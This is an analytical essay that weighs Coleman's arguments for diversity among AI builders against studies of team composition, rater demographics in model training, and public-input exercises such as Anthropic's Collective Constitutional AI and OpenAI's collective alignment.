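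The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their identities only afterwards. The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ student made an average of 6.92 clearly fair decisions out of a possible 16, compared with 6.50 for the other 14 pairs. They rejected more of the harmful features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the helpful ones (1.69 against 2.21). The paper's title is much too strong for a difference of less than half a decision, in a sample the researchers themselves considered too small for significance tests. The researchers also report slightly fewer outright mistakes by the LGBTQ-diverse pairs, 2.15 against 2.29. But if every pair rated every feature, the published averages imply one mistake too few for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and one too many for the others, and correcting this makes the two rates practically equal.

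The higher rate of rejection is the more interesting result because it suggests that people who have reason to fear discrimination may be quicker to reject a harmful feature, which is roughly what Coleman would expect. A larger experiment could test this. It should also separate mixed pairs from pairs in which both students are LGBTQ, because Magalhães and colleagues counted both as diverse. If pairs of two LGBTQ students did best, the advantage would come from their particular experience rather than from variety within the pair.

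Professionals often say that diversity helps. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company with offices in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees credited diverse colleagues with spotting bias and bringing empathy to the work. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), also based on practitioners' accounts, lists a homogeneous team among the warning signs of a biased system. These accounts help explain how a colleague might help, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people can recall only the faults that somebody noticed.

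Attitudes may matter as well as identity. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 American programmers to messages that made them feel more or less responsible for what technology does. The message that increased their sense of responsibility made programmers more willing to correct bias, chiefly those who were comfortable with inequality between groups. More egalitarian programmers were willing whichever message they received. The researchers call this willingness "moral imagination", as Coleman does, and their result suggests that managers can encourage it in the staff they already have. However, the study measured programmers' intentions, not their code, and most of Cowgill's engineers did not follow the guide to reducing bias even when they had it.

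### The people who rate language models

Developers commonly adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, so a rater's opinions can enter the product more directly than an engineer's. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time.

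The raters' identity did change the models. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and using white instead of Black raters raised it by 0.046. In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more severely produced the model with the better score. This supports Coleman's idea of predictable inheritance more than any result in Cowgill's experiment, although the people studied were paid raters, not the engineers and executives she usually has in mind. Another language model did the scoring, so the scores partly reflect that model's standards.

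The method of handling disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by only 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Having more ratings to learn from does not seem to be the reason, because averaging them into a single score worked almost as well. A company could recruit a perfectly representative set of raters and still lose much of the benefit if an engineer chose majority voting. Raters from the same group also disagreed with one another a good deal, so a person's gender or politics is only a rough guide to how they will rate an answer.

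Models can now do the rating themselves, so researchers have studied whose opinions they reproduce. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports no general tendency for language models to agree with one demographic group over another. Which group they agreed with most depended on the dataset. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, it also varied between models. If a narrow workforce passed its outlook on to everything it made, models should agree most with the same group more consistently than this. However, neither study compared the models with the people who had built them, so a subtler influence remains possible.

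### Which of Coleman's claims the studies reach

Of Coleman's claims that these studies address, the claim that builders pass on predictable prejudices has the least support. Cowgill's experiment weakens it for engineers, and Ali's supports a modest version of it for raters. The audits can't settle it because they examine finished products without information about who made them. *Gender Shades*, the interviews and the student pairs are consistent with her milder claim about what builders overlook, but none of them shows that an insider would catch more than a paid outside tester. The research on groups supports a small general advantage for varied teams but doesn't establish whether they make fairer systems. None of these studies addresses her claim that investors favour people like themselves.

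A better test would give mixed and uniform teams the same vague request, such as "help us hire good people", and let them choose the goal, the data and the checks. Half the teams of each kind would also have access to outside testers. If mixed teams built fairer systems even when both kinds had outside testers, Coleman would have good evidence for changing who is on the team.

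## Coleman's proposals and attempts to widen participation

Besides changing who works on AI teams, Coleman's remedies involve schools, investors, governments and the general public. Some would give newcomers far more influence than others would. Suppose the company with the hiring model wants to include people who have taken career breaks. It could employ one as a developer, who might catch mistakes every day but would still have to obey her manager. It could consult a thousand of them. They could speak more freely than an employee, but the company could ignore them. Or it could let their representatives veto the model. Employing or consulting people may be enough to catch faults that the builders overlooked, but Coleman's belief that everyone deserves "a voice and a say" seems to call for giving them at least some power to decide.

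### Teaching ethics to engineers

Coleman is most specific about education. In Nautilus she wants courses on ethics, values and human rights to become a standard part of computer science and engineering degrees. She also blames early specialisation for keeping scientists and humanities students apart, and wants them to work together. On Getting Smart she said she would soon speak to humanities professors about bringing AI and robotics into their courses. She was enthusiastic when the host described a Pittsburgh school district that works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach AI ethics to all its middle-school pupils. She said children are "born open and accepting" and that society then teaches them to fear people unlike themselves. She wants them to grow up thinking of AI as something they can help to shape, whether or not they become programmers.

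These courses would mainly respond to her claim that well-meaning builders miss the obvious. But they could replace diversity as easily as support it, because if a course can teach similar students to notice problems they have never experienced, there is less reason to change who is in the class.

It is hard to establish whether a course can do this. A survey at the end of term can show that students care more about fairness, but not whether they will build fairer systems years later, which is what matters. In Cowgill's experiment, most of the engineers who received a guide to correcting biased data did not follow it, and a discussion of values would not have taught them the correction either. Coleman's proposed courses would therefore probably need a good deal of supervised practice. She doesn't say what the courses would contain or what universities should drop to make room for them.

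### Bringing other people into laboratories

In The Irish Times, Coleman asks engineers, executives and politicians to invite social scientists, activists and human rights advocates into "the technology conversation". She doesn't say how much influence they would have, and the invitation could mean a permanent job or an afternoon workshop.

Some companies have begun to involve social scientists and civil rights experts. Around the time Coleman was writing her book, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* announced a plan to hire social scientists full time. The company wanted to train models on people's answers to questions about what they want, and needed to know how emotion and bias affect those answers. The work is useful, but the researchers would be helping with a goal the company had already chosen. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, Sloane objects to this sort of limited role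 and argues that technologists should make full use of the social sciences. Context's *At tech companies, let's share the reins* praises Airbnb for giving the civil rights expert Laura Murphy a central role in fighting discrimination on its platform. It also criticizes the trust and safety teams at technology companies as "siloed and splintered", so companies can employ experts who have little contact with the people who design the product.

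The philosophers Stinson and Vlaad (2024) give the best defence of this remedy in *A feeling for the algorithm*. They discuss a video of an automatic soap dispenser that works for a white man's hand and a white paper towel, but not for a Black man's hand. They point out that computer scientists commonly test programs on themselves first, and that the three most-cited papers on face recognition all include their authors' own faces among the test images. A team's make-up could plausibly affect its product in this way without anyone being prejudiced.

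However, Stinson and Vlaad think this argument for diversity is weak on its own, because most AI does not detect human bodies and nobody can represent every group. They add that a token hire without allies or power changes little and may leave the field exhausted. They prefer what they call emergent expertise, in which people with different kinds of knowledge work out together what none of them could have learned alone. One of their examples is AIDS research, where scientists learned from people in the affected community. This approach would add to Coleman's proposal the conditions that newcomers can communicate with the engineers and have some power to change the design.

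Coleman also praises groups that help people enter the field. Girls Who Code and Black Girls Code teach young people, while Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI connect people who already work or study in AI. The rise in Black attendance at NeurIPS after the founding of Black in AI is encouraging, but higher attendance does not necessarily mean that more Black people are being hired. A company could sponsor such a group every year without changing whom it hires or promotes.

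### Smaller firms and open models

Coleman wants investors and governments to encourage "smaller, more agile, and more diverse companies". She doesn't specify the incentives or how to ensure the companies are diverse. Diversity may be harder for small firms than for large ones because, as Stinson and Vlaad observe, a start-up may not have enough employees to include even the groups that civil rights law protects.

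Investing in start-ups is meant to break investors' habit of funding people like themselves, but Coleman says the technology giants quickly buy up small AI companies. If a founder sells to Google, her staff and ideas end up in one of the companies she was meant to compete with. Limits on takeovers would help, but in Nautilus Coleman treats governments' reluctance to restrain big companies as a trend to work around by investing in start-ups and educating the public.

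Coleman is more ambitious about government in other interviews. When the host of Getting Smart asked how to make politics more responsive, she referred him to a chapter of her book that covers subjects including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and changes to companies' quarterly reports to investors. She also blamed political deadlock on the two-party system. A basic income might widen participation by allowing people without savings to take the risk of starting a company, although she did not make that argument in the interview. Her answer about government itself was a general call for more equity, empathy and ethics in leadership. She was more concrete about international rules in Seattle24x7, where she proposed climate agreements and the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons as models for AI treaties.

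Coleman's suggestion that developers use more open-source algorithms has been adopted more widely than most of her ideas. Companies including Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have released models with weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) that anyone can download. A university in Nairobi could adapt one of these models to a local language without asking permission, which benefits people who don't work for an AI company. However, people can also use this access to remove a model's safeguards.

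But by the time the university downloads the model, the developer has already chosen the training data and the original goals, and it can withhold the next version. Openness has therefore spread control over using and modifying models much more than control over making them. Although open models are widely available, three companies still make a large share of notable models.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

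Coleman's most ambitious proposal is a shared "moral compass" that a broad group would design and developers would apply to all AI. She does not explain how to choose the group or settle its disagreements. Two companies have tried a smaller exercise in which members of the public help decide how an AI system should behave.

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers against the principles and learns to prefer the ones that fit best. In 2023 Anthropic and a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write a different list. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

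For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because their survey company did not offer that option. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

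Software divided the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed, so overall popularity alone did not decide which statements were kept. If 98 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 85 per cent of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports is hardly more popular overall, but it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

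*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI, but also as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this problem, because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 3 per cent of voters were blind and were spread across both groups, a statement could easily pass even if all of them opposed it.

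About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, and it included a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's tended to discourage bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People found them about equally helpful, but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. On a standard test of stereotyping, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a relatively large improvement for disability. This is good evidence that consulting the public can improve a model, although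 the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. It is weaker evidence for Coleman's argument about staffing, because the same researchers trained both models.

One result is awkward for Coleman in another way, because she wants a representative group to teach machines "who, what and why we are". The model with the public's constitution reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public group, which was roughly representative, had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

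The public never had the final decision. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, and kept 95 ideas to match the length of Anthropic's list. They also excluded a request that the AI report illegal activity, reasoning that a chatbot could not do so. That exclusion would be harder to justify now that AI agents can send emails. Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

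### OpenAI's thousand reviewers

OpenAI's exercise was more international but gave participants less to decide. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each received five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, and compared its rankings with the participants'. The participants did not review the Spec themselves.

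The rankings matched about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec, but acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its rankings. They may therefore have matched people's rankings partly because of that training, even where the Spec was unclear. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

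Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said it would be less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The immediate result was new wording in the Spec. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't compare trained models to show how behaviour changed.

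OpenAI introduced the exercise by saying that "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave", but its own staff still make the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company lists collective alignment among its ways of gathering public feedback. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users direct its models.

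This arrangement gives Coleman a stronger argument for diverse hiring than most of those she makes. As long as employees make the final decision, people who want a fair process have reason to care who those employees are. An employee can propose a rule, defend it in meetings and try again the next year, while a participant in Kenya can only rank some answers.

Outsiders can also press for changes uninvited. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues recommend that Anthropic cite human rights law in Claude's constitution. This would give the constitution's values a source outside the company, although Coleman points out that governments often fail to enforce such law.

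Others want to give the public its own institutions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies to be central to international AI governance. These plans come closer to what Coleman means by having a say than either company's exercise does, but someone would still have to make the laboratories comply.

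### Would the powerful cooperate?

Randall Amster makes roughly this objection in the New York Journal of Books. He likes Coleman's vision but finds her explanation of how to achieve it lacking. He also doubts that the people who now hold power want what she wants, since they tend to centralise control and go ahead without anyone's consent.

Amster is a little harsh about the means, because Coleman does make definite proposals, including compulsory ethics courses and open-source software. He is right that she seldom says who would pay for a change or force a reluctant company to accept it. Her best reply to his doubt about the powerful is on Getting Smart, where she agrees that present economic and political systems stand in the way and calls for new ones. This clears her of naivety but makes her task harder, because the same powerful people would resist the new systems too. The two public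 input exercises fit Amster's view fairly well. Both companies asked for advice but kept the right to refuse it, and Coleman does not explain why they would give up that right.

Publishers Weekly's review of *A Human Algorithm* (2019) calls the book "relentlessly, if unconvincingly, optimistic". The reviewer notes that Coleman expects AI to replace about 45 per cent of American jobs and overtake human intelligence, yet believes that machines can be fairer and more empathetic than their makers. Coleman told Getting Smart that people must not give up hope and that the future will probably fall somewhere between the best and worst predictions. That is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. In The Next Web she writes that nobody knew people could reach the moon or break the Enigma code until they tried. All her examples are successes, and a list of failed attempts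 would be just as easy to write. The model with the public's constitution was less biased, which is better evidence for her because it shows that people can deliberately make a machine somewhat fairer.

Other reviewers were more favourable. Kirkus Reviews called the book "earnest" and "meaty", and accepted that a writer on such large and unsettled questions has to rely on conjecture. Porchlight's review (2019) praised many of her suggestions, including the idea of giving AI good literary fiction to make it more empathetic. The reviewer doubted that the whole world would follow any ethical framework but thought the discussion worthwhile. Coleman invites readers to treat the book as the start of a discussion when she describes the "human algorithm" of her title as "a map for going in" to a forest, not for getting out. Readers who do so will forgive its missing details more easily than Amster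 does. But those details matter if time is short, as Coleman also insists it is.

### Whose viewpoints count?

Some critics object to diversity itself as an aim, or to how its supporters measure it. Stinson and Vlaad discuss a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that diversity programmes would bring in unqualified people, and that conservative men were a marginalised group whose viewpoints the company should promote. They reject most of the memo's argument, but agree that the number of women on a team is a poor guide to whether it includes the people who are really missing.

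Coleman can accept that point, because she asks for a variety of viewpoints as well as races and genders. It is less clear whether she would include people who reject her idea of fairness. Her call in Nautilus for "the largest possible spectrum of thought" suggests she would. But in The Irish Times she wants the whole discussion to be firmly guided by moral imagination, which she defines partly as a desire to overcome discrimination. An engineer who thinks diversity programmes are discriminatory might not be included.

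She also does not say what a representative team would represent. Stinson and Vlaad distinguish a group with equal numbers from each category from one whose makeup matches a particular population. Coleman's phrase "representative of all we are" suggests a match with humanity, but in a team of 100 that matched the world's population, only about four people would be American. Companies in California are unlikely to hire on that basis, though a worldwide consultation could come much closer to matching humanity.

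A different objection is that diversity aims can make AI less accurate. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) see the order and the purchasing rules that followed it as part of the government's growing interest in the values of AI models. They warn that regulating the documents in which companies set out those values conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

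Coleman wrote her book years before the order, but her comments on Google Photos include a good reply to it. She wants software to label living beings "as what they truly are," and that demand for accuracy applies equally to a picture that shows the American founders as the wrong race. She also wants AI teams to include experts from outside computing, and a historian would probably have spotted that mistake.

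Coleman's hope that politicians could agree on values for machines looks misplaced in the United States, where those values have become another subject of political dispute. Ordinary people may be easier to bring together. In Anthropic's exercise, about 85 per cent of participants voted one way on a typical statement and 10 per cent the other, with the rest undecided. But most of those statements were general principles, such as being respectful or unbiased. OpenAI's participants judged particular answers, and they disagreed most with the company's rules on politics, sex and conspiracy theories.
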